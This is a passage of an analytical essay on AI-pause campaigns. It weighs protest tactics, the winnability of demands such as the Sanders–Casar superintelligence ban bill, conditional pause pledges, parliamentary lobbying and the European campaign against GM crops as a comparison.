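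Violence over AI doesn't require a belief in extinction either. Days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre, and left a note that read "No data centers". Princeton University's Bridging Divides Initiative, which tracks political violence, counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centres. A campaign that focused on electricity bills instead of extinction would still have to be careful about how it named people.

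### How extreme tactics affect support

An attack may change what people think of a campaign even if the campaign had nothing to do with it. *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, reports six experiments in which participants learned about protesters who used either moderate tactics or more extreme ones, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. The movements ranged from animal rights to opposition to abortion. In all six experiments, participants supported a movement less if it used extreme tactics, and in five they also became less supportive of its cause.

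The researchers concluded that the effect arose because observers considered the extreme tactics immoral, felt less connected to the protesters and stopped seeing them as people like themselves. The dilemma in the title is that the same tactics can attract attention and put pressure on institutions, so a group may have to choose between publicity and public support.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), a later study by Brent Simpson and two of the same researchers, Willer and Feinberg, seems at first to contradict this. The researchers ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one on animal rights and one on climate change. Participants all read the same description of a moderate group, along with a description of another group in the same movement. The researchers varied whether the other group had radical aims and whether it used radical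 tactics, such as property destruction or violence. Support for the moderate group rose when the other group used radical tactics, because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. Radical aims alone did not have this effect.

The findings are compatible, because the first study measured support for the people who used extreme tactics and the second measured support for more moderate groups in the same movement. Which finding applies to PauseAI after an attack depends on whether the public can tell it apart from the attacker. Participants in the second study read clear descriptions of two separate groups. A newspaper reader in April 2026 had to tell PauseAI apart from Stop AI, and both apart from a man who had posted in their forums, while some commentators were calling him a "PauseAI activist".

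There is some evidence of the radical flank effect outside the laboratory. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed the British public before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group that was not involved. But sitting above a motorway is far less extreme than trying to kill someone in his home, and none of these studies shows that a movement benefits from attempted murder. The effect also depends on a distinction between moderates and radicals, which a campaign would lose if it welcomed such a benefit.

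### Rules for naming people

The rules that PauseAI and Stop AI described after the attack mostly concern conduct. PauseAI bans violence and lawbreaking, and moderates its server. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told Goldman that she had "kicked out" the founders of Stop AI because they wanted to break the law. She also said that PauseAI US vets volunteers and tightly controls its messaging. Stop AI accepts civil disobedience, such as blocking doors, but says it is committed to nonviolence in actions and statements.

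Mowshowitz also wants campaigners to stop calling people "evil" or "murderers", even if they believe it, and to stop saying that AI companies brought violence on themselves or that violence is the inevitable result of not stopping them. He would still let campaigners say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die, because that describes "cause and effect" rather than moral blame. He thought PauseAI's own response to the attack went too far when it presented a thriving pause movement as the way to avoid such violence, since this could inflame the situation for little gain.

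His distinction is useful, but an injustice frame needs some moral blame. Compare two ways of describing the boss of Alpha, one of the two imaginary AI companies:

"Alpha's boss is murdering your children."

"Alpha's boss thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that AI will kill your children, and he refuses to back a law that would stop every company from building it."

The first sentence accuses him of a crime he hasn't committed and implies that he must be stopped immediately. The second still blames him, but for a decision he could change tomorrow, and it directs the reader's anger towards a law. PauseAI's chant of "reckless" is closer to the second sentence, though it leaves out the law.

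Where campaigners make the accusation matters too. A march past a company's office confronts an executive in his public role, whereas a crowd at his house frightens his family and shows everyone where he lives. Mowshowitz condemned the San Francisco Standard for printing Altman's address and a photograph of his house in a story about the danger to him. Organisers can leave home addresses out of their leaflets and posts without weakening the case for a pause.

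## Is a pause a demand that can be won?

People who are angry with an executive still need something to ask for. In the shelter example, the residents wanted the council to require monthly inspections, which the council could do on a specific day. Pause campaigns want companies around the world to stop developing their main product, and it isn't obvious who could agree to that or when.

### What organisers look for in a demand

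Some of the best-known advice on choosing a demand comes from the Midwest Academy, a school for organisers founded in Chicago in 1973. In its manual, *Organizing for Social Change*, Kim Bobo, Jackie Kendall and Steve Max distinguish a problem from an issue. A problem is a condition people dislike, such as dirty air. An issue is a solution they could win, such as a filter on the local power station's chimney.

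Four tests in the manual's long checklist for choosing an issue are particularly hard for a pause to meet. The demand should be specific enough that people can tell whether they have won. People should feel deeply about it, or they won't give their time to it. Somebody must be able to grant it, and organisers should identify a person rather than an institution. It should also be winnable soon enough for members to gain confidence and try for something larger.

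The inspections clause easily passes the checklist. Forty cold people care about it, the councillors can vote for it on Tuesday, and everyone will know the result by Wednesday. Like most organisers' advice, the checklist comes from experience rather than experiments, though the homeless groups that Cress and Snow studied did win more when they had clear remedies.

### What would stop, and until when

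The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 was unusually exact about time, asking for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. According to the letter's wording, reproduced in a draft bill on data centres from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026), the pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs couldn't arrange a pause quickly. It is easy to check whether six months have passed, but harder to tell whether an unfinished model will be more powerful than GPT-4, because a company can find out for certain only by training it.

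The same draft quotes a later call, from Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others, for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that the work could be done safely and controllably, along with strong public support. A condition fits the purpose of the halt better than a date, since six months can pass without anyone making AI safer. But someone has to decide when the consensus is broad enough.

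PauseAI also wants a conditional pause, in which humanity would not build superintelligent systems until it knew how to keep them safe and under control. Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, describe the demand as a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, eventually secured by a binding international treaty. The treaty would stop the training of the most capable systems everywhere, with ways to check compliance and a permanent body to enforce it.

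The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted an agreement of this general kind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances in AI until development can go ahead without risking extinction, geopolitical instability or misuse. Governments signing it would be a win of some kind for campaigners, but they would have to rely on inspectors to confirm that the dangerous work had stopped.

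*what happens after we stop ai*, a LessWrong post, proposes waiting until a halt has begun to decide what follows it. It compares a halt to turning off a stove burner, which people can later choose whether to relight. People have very different ideas about AI's role in society, so an argument about the future could split a coalition that agrees on stopping. Waiting is sensible advice for an organiser, but it is less useful to a politician, whose opponents will immediately ask how long the halt would last.

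Irreplaceable has three goals, which it calls a say, a stake and a slowdown. A say means that ordinary Americans decide how and where AI gets used, and a stake means an economy that works for everyone. The slowdown means preventing the development of AI systems that pose existential risks, which sounds more like a ban. For its October walkout, the group used the word "freeze", borrowed from the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. KQED described the walkout as a call for a freeze on rapid AI development and for more thoughtful regulation by Congress. A company could comply with a freeze on *rapid* development by continuing more slowly.

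Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* has a much clearer timetable. The group wants to agree on a federal agenda with its allies in 2027 and ask every politician to endorse the say, the stake and the slowdown in 2028. In 2029 it would press a new president and Congress to act within a hundred days, so that binding rules become law by 1 January 2030. People who walked out in October 2026 under the slogan "Freeze AI Now" would therefore wait more than three years for those rules.

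### The Sanders and Casar bill

The most detailed demand for a pause is now a bill in Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Sanders had first written to the AI executives Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg in August, telling them to "stop building machines that humans cannot control" and warning that senators would act if they didn't, as Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) reported.

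The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The ban would cover any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations. It would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

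After the pause, a company would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill also bans systems that show early signs of superintelligence, such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar compare this penalty with existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and say companies would face the "corporate death penalty".

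A threshold in operations is more practical than "more powerful than GPT-4" because a company can calculate the number before it starts training. Outside researchers estimate that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The bill would therefore set its threshold slightly lower than the 2023 letter did, although the best models are now far more capable than GPT-4.

The bill's condition for ending the pause is stranger, because a department can hire its staff and publish its rules without anyone having learned to control advanced AI. A president who wanted development to resume could fill the posts quickly and approve weak rules, while one who opposed it could leave the posts empty for years. The ban on superintelligence would remain after the pause, but officials would have to decide which systems it covered. The sponsors' summary, written before the bill, applied the term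 to systems that match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and a lawyer could argue that the best models of 2026 already do.

| Demand | What would stop | Who would act | Until when | How people would know they had won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI labs, or failing that governments | At least six months | The labs halt, and outsiders can check |
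| PauseAI's treaty | Training the most capable general AI | Governments together | People know how to keep superintelligence safe and controlled | Governments sign, and inspectors confirm the halt |
| Irreplaceable's slowdown | Developing AI that poses existential risks | Congress and a new president | A lasting legal barrier | Binding rules by 1 January 2030 |
| Sanders and Casar's pause | Developing systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations or more | Congress and the president | The new department has its staff and rules | The bill becomes law |
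| Sanders and Casar's ban | Superintelligence | Congress and the president | Permanently | The bill becomes law |

### How the demands do on the tests

The letter and the bill are the most specific. Irreplaceable probably evokes the strongest feelings, because it connects the slowdown to jobs, children and electricity bills. But a nurse who is furious about layoffs may not care how many operations went into training a model, so her strong feelings about AI don't automatically become support for this remedy.

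It is often unclear who could grant a demand for a pause. The 2023 letter called on every lab to pause, so no single lab could grant it. Stop the AI Race deals with this by asking each chief executive to promise a pause if all the others credibly do the same. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, found this demand so elegant that he joined the march. A treaty would need the agreement of at least the American and Chinese leaders, and Roll Call reported in September that Donald Trump had repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

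The bill's targets are easier to find, since every American has a representative and two senators, but it isn't winnable soon. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gives it "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much weaker rules. Even some natural allies held back. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach" was necessary. Casar acknowledged that others objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill tells the new department to work with the State Department towards such an agreement, but the American pause would take effect without one.

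The bill will also lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Resistbot's *No More Blank Checks for AI*, an online petition that people can send to their own members of Congress, asks members to cosponsor the bill before then. The petition showed 86 signatures.

That number is tiny, but the petition shows how a bill can break one enormous demand into hundreds of small ones. A single representative can't halt AI, but she can add her name to H.R. 10538, and her constituents can check whether she has. Each name added is a win for a local group. Sanders seems to value the bill partly as a way to make people take a position. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," he said (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). Cappelletti quotes an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer who support the bill, and campaigners could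 ask these employees' bosses why they don't support it too.

### Why PauseAI asks for one thing

Fournes and da Rui defend PauseAI's demand without claiming that anyone will grant it soon. They want more policy proposals, but think proposals won't be enough while politicians see no organised group of voters who care about the risk. They imagine a member of the European Parliament (MEP) who gets an excellent briefing from an expert and believes most of it. She does nothing, because acting would mean fighting an industry that her government is courting, and none of her constituents has written to her about AI. They say this is close to what happened at PauseAI's conference in Brussels, where the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with them but asked for more public support.

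On this view, the movement's job is to supply constituents. A thousand clumsy letters would do, because the expert has already made the argument and the letters only have to show that voters care. But people won't organise around what da Rui and Fournes call "a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options". They need one clear demand, and a pause is the one that would most directly buy time. The two call it "an instrument, not our end goal", and say they would back a better way to prevent catastrophe if one appeared. Voters who organise for a pause would also help pass any other serious safety law.

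They also answer the objection that a pause is impossible. Many people stay out of the campaign because they believe nobody can stop the race, and the race continues partly because they stay out. A movement can weaken that belief by growing. This reasoning has limits, because a demand wrongly thought impossible looks the same from the outside as one that is impossible.

Da Rui and Fournes don't expect steady progress towards a treaty. They list five conditions for a pause: a visible public mandate, agreement among elites, enough political will in several major powers, a technical plan ready to use, and a movement able to exploit a sudden crisis. These conditions are linked. A public mandate makes it safer for experts and ministers to speak up, and a crisis could supply political will in many countries at once. If each condition had an even chance of being met, these links would make all five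 more likely to be met together than the one in 32 chance they would have if they were independent. PauseAI's strategy depends on the links being strong.

Gamson's warning about manipulation applies here too. A volunteer who thinks she is marching for a treaty might feel used if she learned that the organisers mainly wanted to show politicians how many people turned out. PauseAI can answer that it has published its reasoning and does want the treaty. She would be more likely to feel used if the leaders switched to a "better lever" that she never agreed to.

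### Can a movement go years without winning?

A tenants' group that asks for twelve repairs and gets three has won a partial victory, but a campaign for a worldwide treaty could recruit for ten years and still have no treaty. The difference is partly due to the problem itself. In the example of Alpha and Beta, the first company to stop brings only one-ninth of the benefit and the rest comes when the second stops too, so campaigners have a reason to refuse to settle for one company.

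Volunteers still need a reason to return after several marches, and believing that protest works seems to matter about as much as anger. A group with no victories has to look to other movements for evidence that protest works.

PauseAI can offer its members signs of growth instead, such as a bigger march or a meeting with a minister. Da Rui and Fournes report that it has built groups in more than 15 countries for under $600,000 in total. That is an achievement, but members may eventually ask what the growth has changed. Money is a more immediate limit. Da Rui and Fournes expected PauseAI's funds to run out in October 2026.

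### Leicht's case against a movement

Anton Leicht thinks building a popular movement for AI safety would do harm even if it went well. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, he argues that people join a movement for a specific demand and judge its success by that demand, so its leaders can't easily change it. Changing it can feel like a betrayal and split the group. But the best AI policy changes as Chinese models catch up or developers find new ways to improve a model after its initial training. He says demands such as a pause at GPT-4's level or a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would already be unworkable.

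The 2023 letter used the first as its line, and Sanders and Casar put the second into their bill a year after Leicht wrote. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a precise demand. PauseAI's wording avoids it, because "the most capable systems" will mean something different in 2028 without anyone rewriting the demand. But that wording also makes victory harder to recognise. Campaigners could keep the demand general and let a regulator update the number, as long as their members understand that the number isn't what they are fighting for.

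Leicht also points out that AI safety campaigners can't measure whether the risk of extinction is falling. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because they could count deaths and see whether each change helped. Some apparent victories for AI safety could make things worse, for example if companies stopped releasing their most advanced models but kept using them internally. The smaller policies that experts favour, such as transparency rules or protection for whistleblowers, aren't exciting enough to keep large numbers of people involved.

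Leicht's comparison with Brexit is less convincing. The campaign to leave the European Union united people with very different complaints behind one policy. Leicht says AI safety has no goal of that size, but a worldwide pause seems to be one. The Leave campaign also shows that people will work for years for a yes-or-no demand. Leicht makes a better point when he says that Leave supporters couldn't easily be redirected afterwards, which counts against PauseAI's hope that people who organise for a pause will help with other laws too.

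Leicht and PauseAI disagree most sharply about how a politician would respond to such supporters. Da Rui and Fournes expect public pressure to make any serious safety policy easier to pass. Leicht expects the politician to look for the smallest concession that will satisfy them. If her constituents demand "a pause" and she votes for labels on AI-generated pictures, many of them may not notice the difference. That substitution would be harder if they demanded a specific bill by name.

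Leicht also worries that organised support looks less genuine than spontaneous support. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposal that would have stopped states from regulating AI, and he thinks the opposition carried weight because it looked like real public feeling. Politicians don't care much about winning over 5,000 activists, but they do care if those activists are a sign of a wider mood. They will discount that sign if they learn that wealthy funders created it. PauseAI UK's surge in sign-ups in the autumn of 2026 weakens this argument, because it followed a researcher's resignation that no funder had arranged.

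Leicht would prefer small groups that speak for particular people, such as artists on copyright. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has made progress with legislation on child sexual abuse material. These groups can win, and their mistakes wouldn't discredit AI safety experts. But copyright law and child protection leave companies free to build larger models, so his plan relies on experts to obtain any limits on frontier AI, though the MEP in Brussels had already heard from experts.

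### The promise Google made in Seoul

PauseAI has run one campaign that does much better on the Midwest Academy's tests. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other companies promised to report publicly on the abilities and risks of their most advanced models, and to say whether outsiders, such as government safety institutes, had taken part in testing. On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its best model, without a safety report. It published a brief report 22 days later and, on 28 April, a fuller one that mentioned external testers without naming them.

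That June, a few dozen PauseAI supporters held a mock trial of Google DeepMind outside its London office. Leicht cited the campaign's national headlines as a sign of the movement's growth. In August, PauseAI UK published an open letter from 60 British parliamentarians of several parties, including Des Browne, a former defence secretary. The signatories accused Google of failing to honour its promise and asked it to set a timetable for publishing safety reports on future models.

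Google DeepMind told Time magazine that it was keeping its commitments. But it also named three of its outside testers and disclosed that it had given the model to Britain's AI Security Institute only after its public release. When Google launched Gemini 3 that November, it published a safety document with the model and said that the institute had received early access. PauseAI can't claim all the credit, because journalists had criticised the missing report since the spring and European rules requiring documentation for such models had begun to apply in August.

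The campaign accused Google of failing to keep a written promise by the date it was due. People could see that the safety report was missing without estimating the chance of extinction. The demand was small enough for a cautious politician to sign, and Google could meet it by publishing a document. Its weakness was that few people feel strongly about a late safety report, but most people dislike broken promises, so the campaign could still give them a reason to be angry.

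### Do small wins lead to a pause?

Google met most of what the letter asked for without training any fewer models. A company that publishes its reports on time looks more responsible, and some of the parliamentarians may feel they have done their part. The same can happen with local protests. Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors* (2026) notes that they are already frustrating data-centre construction, but residents who keep a data centre out of their town may have no further objection to the industry.

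A small win can still leave a campaign better placed for the next demand. By the end of the summer of 2025, 60 parliamentarians had signed a public complaint about an AI company, which should make PauseAI UK's next conversation with them easier. Safety reports also give campaigners evidence that they couldn't collect themselves. If a company reports that its model can help make a biological weapon, campaigners no longer have to rely on their own predictions when they demand a stop.

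Some companies have also made promises that come much closer to a pause. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office notes that Meta said it would "stop development" and OpenAI that it would "halt further development" if their technology became too dangerous to operate safely and they lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. A campaign to enforce one of these promises could use the same method as the Gemini campaign, and winning it would stop a company from developing a more capable model. But it would be much harder to win, because anyone could see that Google hadn't published a report, while companies mostly judge for themselves whether their safeguards are adequate.

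PauseAI could therefore choose its small demands by what each would make possible. A fixed date for safety reports helps outsiders judge whether a company should stop, and a rule giving them the authority to make that judgment would help more. Paying a town's electricity bills does neither. The organisers could also go back to the 60 parliamentarians and ask them to support a pause. If most refused, that would suggest the Gemini letter had won support for honest reporting and little else.

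## Should campaigns press AI companies or governments?

Google could publish an overdue safety report without falling behind its rivals. If it stopped building new models, they would soon overtake it, and a few dozen protesters outside its London office can't do it comparable harm. To win a halt, campaigners need a target that would lose more by refusing than by agreeing.

### What makes a target give in

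The political scientist Joseph Luders studied why some white business owners and officials in the American South gave in to the civil rights movement while others held out. He compared a target's disruption cost, which is what it loses to boycotts, sit-ins and bad publicity if it refuses, with its concession cost, which is what it loses if it agrees.

Suppose a shopkeeper in 1963 refuses to serve Black customers at his lunch counter, and a boycott costs him $1,000 a week. Desegregating would lose him white customers who spend $600 a week, so he desegregates, whatever he thinks about segregation. Something like this happened in Birmingham, Alabama, where the property tycoon Sidney Smyer led the white elite towards integration during a boycott. "I'm still a segregationist," he said in May 1963, according to ArcaMax's *Black economic boycotts of the civil rights era still offer lessons*.

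Luders (2012) argues in *Local Struggles*, from a series of local cases, that targets also consider what everyone else is likely to do. The shopkeeper loses $600 only if his white customers can go to another segregated lunch counter. If every shop on the street desegregates at the same time, most of that loss disappears.

Luders's two costs give four likely responses:

| | Conceding costs little | Conceding costs a lot |
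|---|---|---|
| **Disruption costs a lot** | Gives in, like the shopkeeper | Wavers, like an AI company whose engineers strike until it stops alone |
| **Disruption costs little** | Goes along with others, like a lawmaker asked to sign a popular statement | Resists, like an AI company that a small crowd asks to stop alone |

The model is easier to apply after a protest than before it, because it's tempting to assume that a protest hurt its target whenever the target gave in. AI companies, though, would lose so much more by giving in than by enduring protests that the difference is clear in advance. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people demonstrated outside its San Francisco headquarters. Police arrested at least four who had blocked the front doors, and Pho (2026), in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, reports that the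 markets "roared" anyway. A company that stopped developing models while its rivals continued would risk "commercial, strategic and technological defeat", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

A legislator has different things to lose than a company does. An MP with a majority of 1,000 loses her seat if 501 of her voters switch to the runner-up, so a fairly small group can frighten her. But if 50,000 people joined PauseAI UK in September and were spread evenly over Britain's 650 constituencies, she would have about 77 of them. They could fill her inbox for a week, but they couldn't unseat her unless they persuaded their neighbours. How much she risks by conceding depends on the request. Signing a statement risks almost nothing, whereas voting against her party could end her hopes of becoming a minister.

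King (2011) argues that disruption should matter more against companies than against the state, because a few senior managers make a company's decisions. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, could announce a halt tomorrow, while an MP who fully agrees with PauseAI would still need more than 300 colleagues to pass a law. But a law would bind every company in the country, not only Anthropic.

### The conditional pledge

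In September 2025, two hunger strikers asked AI companies for a smaller concession. Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, stopped eating outside Anthropic's headquarters. Days later, Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began his own strike outside Google DeepMind's office in London. Trazzi asked Demis Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would halt frontier development if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same (Trazzi, *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind*). The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported that Reichstadter wanted a similar commitment from Anthropic.

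This is a conditional pledge, like the agreement among shopkeepers to desegregate on the same morning. In the example of Alpha and Beta, neither boss would stop alone. If Alpha's boss promises to stop only when Beta stops, Beta won't overtake him and the risk of catastrophe falls to 1%, so a boss who believes the warnings should be glad to sign.

A boss who doesn't believe them may sign too, because he expects Beta to refuse and so never expects to have to keep the promise. This makes the pledge easier to win than a halt, but a signature doesn't show whether the boss believes them. A refusal is more informative. Executives often say they are racing only because their rivals are, and one who won't promise to stop even if every rival does must have another reason.

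Even sincere pledges can fail to stop anyone. If two companies each pledge to stop training once the other has stopped, both can keep their word and carry on training forever. They need a common trigger, such as a rule that everyone stops on the first day of the month after the last company signs.

Companies also have to agree on which of them must sign. If five must sign and each has an independent 80% chance of doing so, the chance that all five will is about 33%. With ten companies, it falls to about 11%. Leaving out the smaller companies makes agreement easier, but one of them could then catch up while the leaders pause.

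It is also unclear what a company would have to stop. Trazzi asked for a halt to development in his own statement, but Business Insider's *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes* (2025) quotes him asking Hassabis to promise not to "release any more frontier models". A company could stop releasing models while training ever more capable ones for its own use, and the public would know less about them.

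Someone would have to check that companies kept a pledge to pause. Explaining why he hadn't signed the 2023 pause letter, Hassabis asked who would have monitored the pause and said it was no use unless the whole world joined, including China. On its event page for a later march, Stop The AI Race (2026) says independent auditors would ensure compliance. Anthropic and OpenAI have since agreed to give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026). Evaluators with that access might well notice a forbidden training run. But a pledge would need them at every company that signs, including any in China, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is likely to stop just because its rivals promise to.

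A company can also take back a voluntary promise. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for its own development work, Anthropic had committed to pausing under certain conditions, but it removed that commitment before spring 2026.

### What the companies answered

Anthropic and DeepMind didn't immediately reply when Business Insider asked about the hunger strikes. In a hunger strike, the striker suffers nearly all the physical harm. The target is hurt only if the public blames him for refusing. Trazzi said he had not been trying to portray Hassabis as a villain. That was fair to Hassabis, but it removed most of the pressure on him.

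The campaign turned to marches, and on 21 March 2026 Stop the AI Race marched from Anthropic's offices to OpenAI's and then to those of Elon Musk's xAI. *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) describes dozens of protesters. Stop the AI Race lists 189 attendees, but that may include people who registered and stayed at home. The organisers told marchers that Hassabis had "taken the first step" and that it was now Musk, Altman and Amodei's turn. *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* (Trazzi, 2026) includes the loss of Anthropic's pause commitment in the background to the march.

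By the march of 11 July, Trazzi had added China to the condition, so each chief executive's promise would depend on both China and the other big AI companies stopping. The addition made the pledge easier for an American executive to accept but less likely to take effect. Trazzi also complained that executives talk about what they "expect" to do, which isn't a commitment.

The companies moved towards the marchers' position that summer, at least in words. In June, Anthropic said that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing", according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026). It wanted several companies in several countries to stop at the same time, under rules that everyone could verify, which is nearly the condition in the pledge. But Anthropic said only that it would be good for the world to have the *option* of a pause. It did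 not say it would pause if the others did.

Within nine hours on 12 September, the leaders of four rival companies endorsed slower development. Amodei published his essay that morning. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) collected their statements, none of which promised to stop anything. Someone who had marched in March could reasonably feel that all four had conceded the argument without making the pledge.

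The marches probably had little to do with it. Altman said he had felt the Hugging Face break-in "viscerally", and it had led OpenAI to pause its own training for a time. Berkowitz adds that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms others would set. If so, the executives were more worried about legislators than about protesters.

Critics of regulation pointed out that the companies were asking for restraint they could already practise. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote about the July staff petition, "It is their company. They could just stop," according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they didn't, people would know their request was "just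 another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that protect them from competition.

Dave Karpf (2026) starts from the same suspicion but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he accepts that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race and was preparing to sell shares by describing a $30 trillion market. He doesn't want the industry to police itself, and his objection applies to the conditional pledge too, because even if every company signed, the same few executives would decide when the danger had passed.

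### Briefing lawmakers

ControlAI has run the most productive campaign aimed at a government, and it has hardly used protest. It began approaching British politicians in December 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. By 5 May 2026, 125 lawmakers had signed its statement, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Ninety-three of them sit at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sit in the devolved legislatures. About three full-time advisers gathered the signatures through more than 160 meetings. Roughly half of the politicians who weren't already supporters signed after meeting them.

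Luders's model explains why so little pressure was needed. The statement warns that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and says that Britain can reduce the risks by keeping its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems, but it doesn't call for a pause. A Labour MP can sign it without contradicting her party, and an opposition peer can use it to remind the government of its promise. The supporters listed in ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* include a former Conservative minister for AI and Des Browne, who also signed the Gemini letter.

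The signatures have led to some parliamentary activity. According to the forum post, ControlAI spearheaded two Lords debates in January 2026 and a cross-party amendment to a government bill in March. The post describes the campaign as among the fastest in recent British political history. That may be true of collecting signatures, but about 46 MPs is only 7% of the Commons, and none of this had yet restricted an AI company.

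In September, ControlAI asked for much more with its Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced. According to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026), the bill would prohibit the development of superintelligence and restrict the systems that could lead to it. But it is a private member's bill without the government's backing, and Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time. ControlAI therefore needs the prime minister's support to pass anything like it.

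Downing Street was a better target for PauseAI UK's demand in November than company offices had been in February, because a British government with a majority can usually pass the laws it wants. Ministers could still ignore a thousand people at fairly little political risk. Briefings and marches may work better together, since a minister who has heard the argument from an adviser and then sees a crowd has a reason to act and some evidence that voters care.

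US lawmakers have begun to see advantages in conceding. Berkowitz wrote that, 51 days before the midterm elections, legislators had realised there were "points to be won by cracking down", and that some were begging the Speaker of the House to keep it in session. Politicians who expect to gain votes by regulating AI don't need protesters to pressure them into it. But, as Leicht fears, they can win those votes with a law much weaker than a pause, so campaigners still have to make the weaker law feel inadequate.

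### How Europe stopped genetically modified crops

Campaigners against genetically modified food faced a similar choice in the 1990s. The American company Monsanto was selling seeds for crops with altered genes, such as crops that could survive weedkiller. Worldwide sales of such seeds rose from about $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999. Monsanto was the obvious culprit, and activists called it "Monsatan", but they had very little power over it because European shoppers didn't buy seeds.

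Shoppers bought their bread and tomato purée from supermarkets, which had no particular reason to defend Monsanto. Friends of the Earth and other groups used leaflets and the press to make shoppers suspicious of genetically modified ingredients. The British chain Iceland dropped them in March 1998, and the other major supermarkets had followed by the spring of 1999. The supermarkets were secondary targets. They couldn't ban a crop, but they could show ministers and seed companies that few people wanted to eat it.

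In Luders's terms, the supermarkets stood to lose more by resisting than by giving in. Worried shoppers could easily take their whole weekly shop to a rival, while a chain that gave in only had to find different soya and maize. Giving in first could even attract customers, whereas an AI company that stopped first would expect to lose them.

European governments had already begun restricting genetically modified crops, so the supermarkets' decision probably strengthened this trend rather than starting it. In 1997 several European countries banned crops that the European Union had approved. In June 1999 five member states refused to approve any more, and Europe entered a de facto moratorium, in which regulators stopped authorising new crops although no law banned them. By 2018 farmers grew genetically modified crops on less than 100,000 hectares in Europe, compared with more than 70 million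 in the United States.

The campaign was also lucky. The mad cow disease crisis of 1996, which had nothing to do with genetic modification, made Europeans distrust officials who told them their food was safe. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to the technology rose from 33% to 51% in Britain and from 46% to 65% in France. Green parties were in government in several countries, and farmers, churches and consumer groups supported the campaign. Its success shows that a movement can stop a profitable technology across a continent without enormous marches. It doesn't show that the campaigners were right, since most scientists consider the approved crops safe.

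AI campaigners have an advantage that the crop campaigners lacked, because people inside the industry publicly share their fears. But they also have a serious disadvantage, because pausing AI could put a country behind in a race that its government considers vital to national security. European countries did not face that risk when they rejected Monsanto's seeds.

### Who could play the supermarkets' part?

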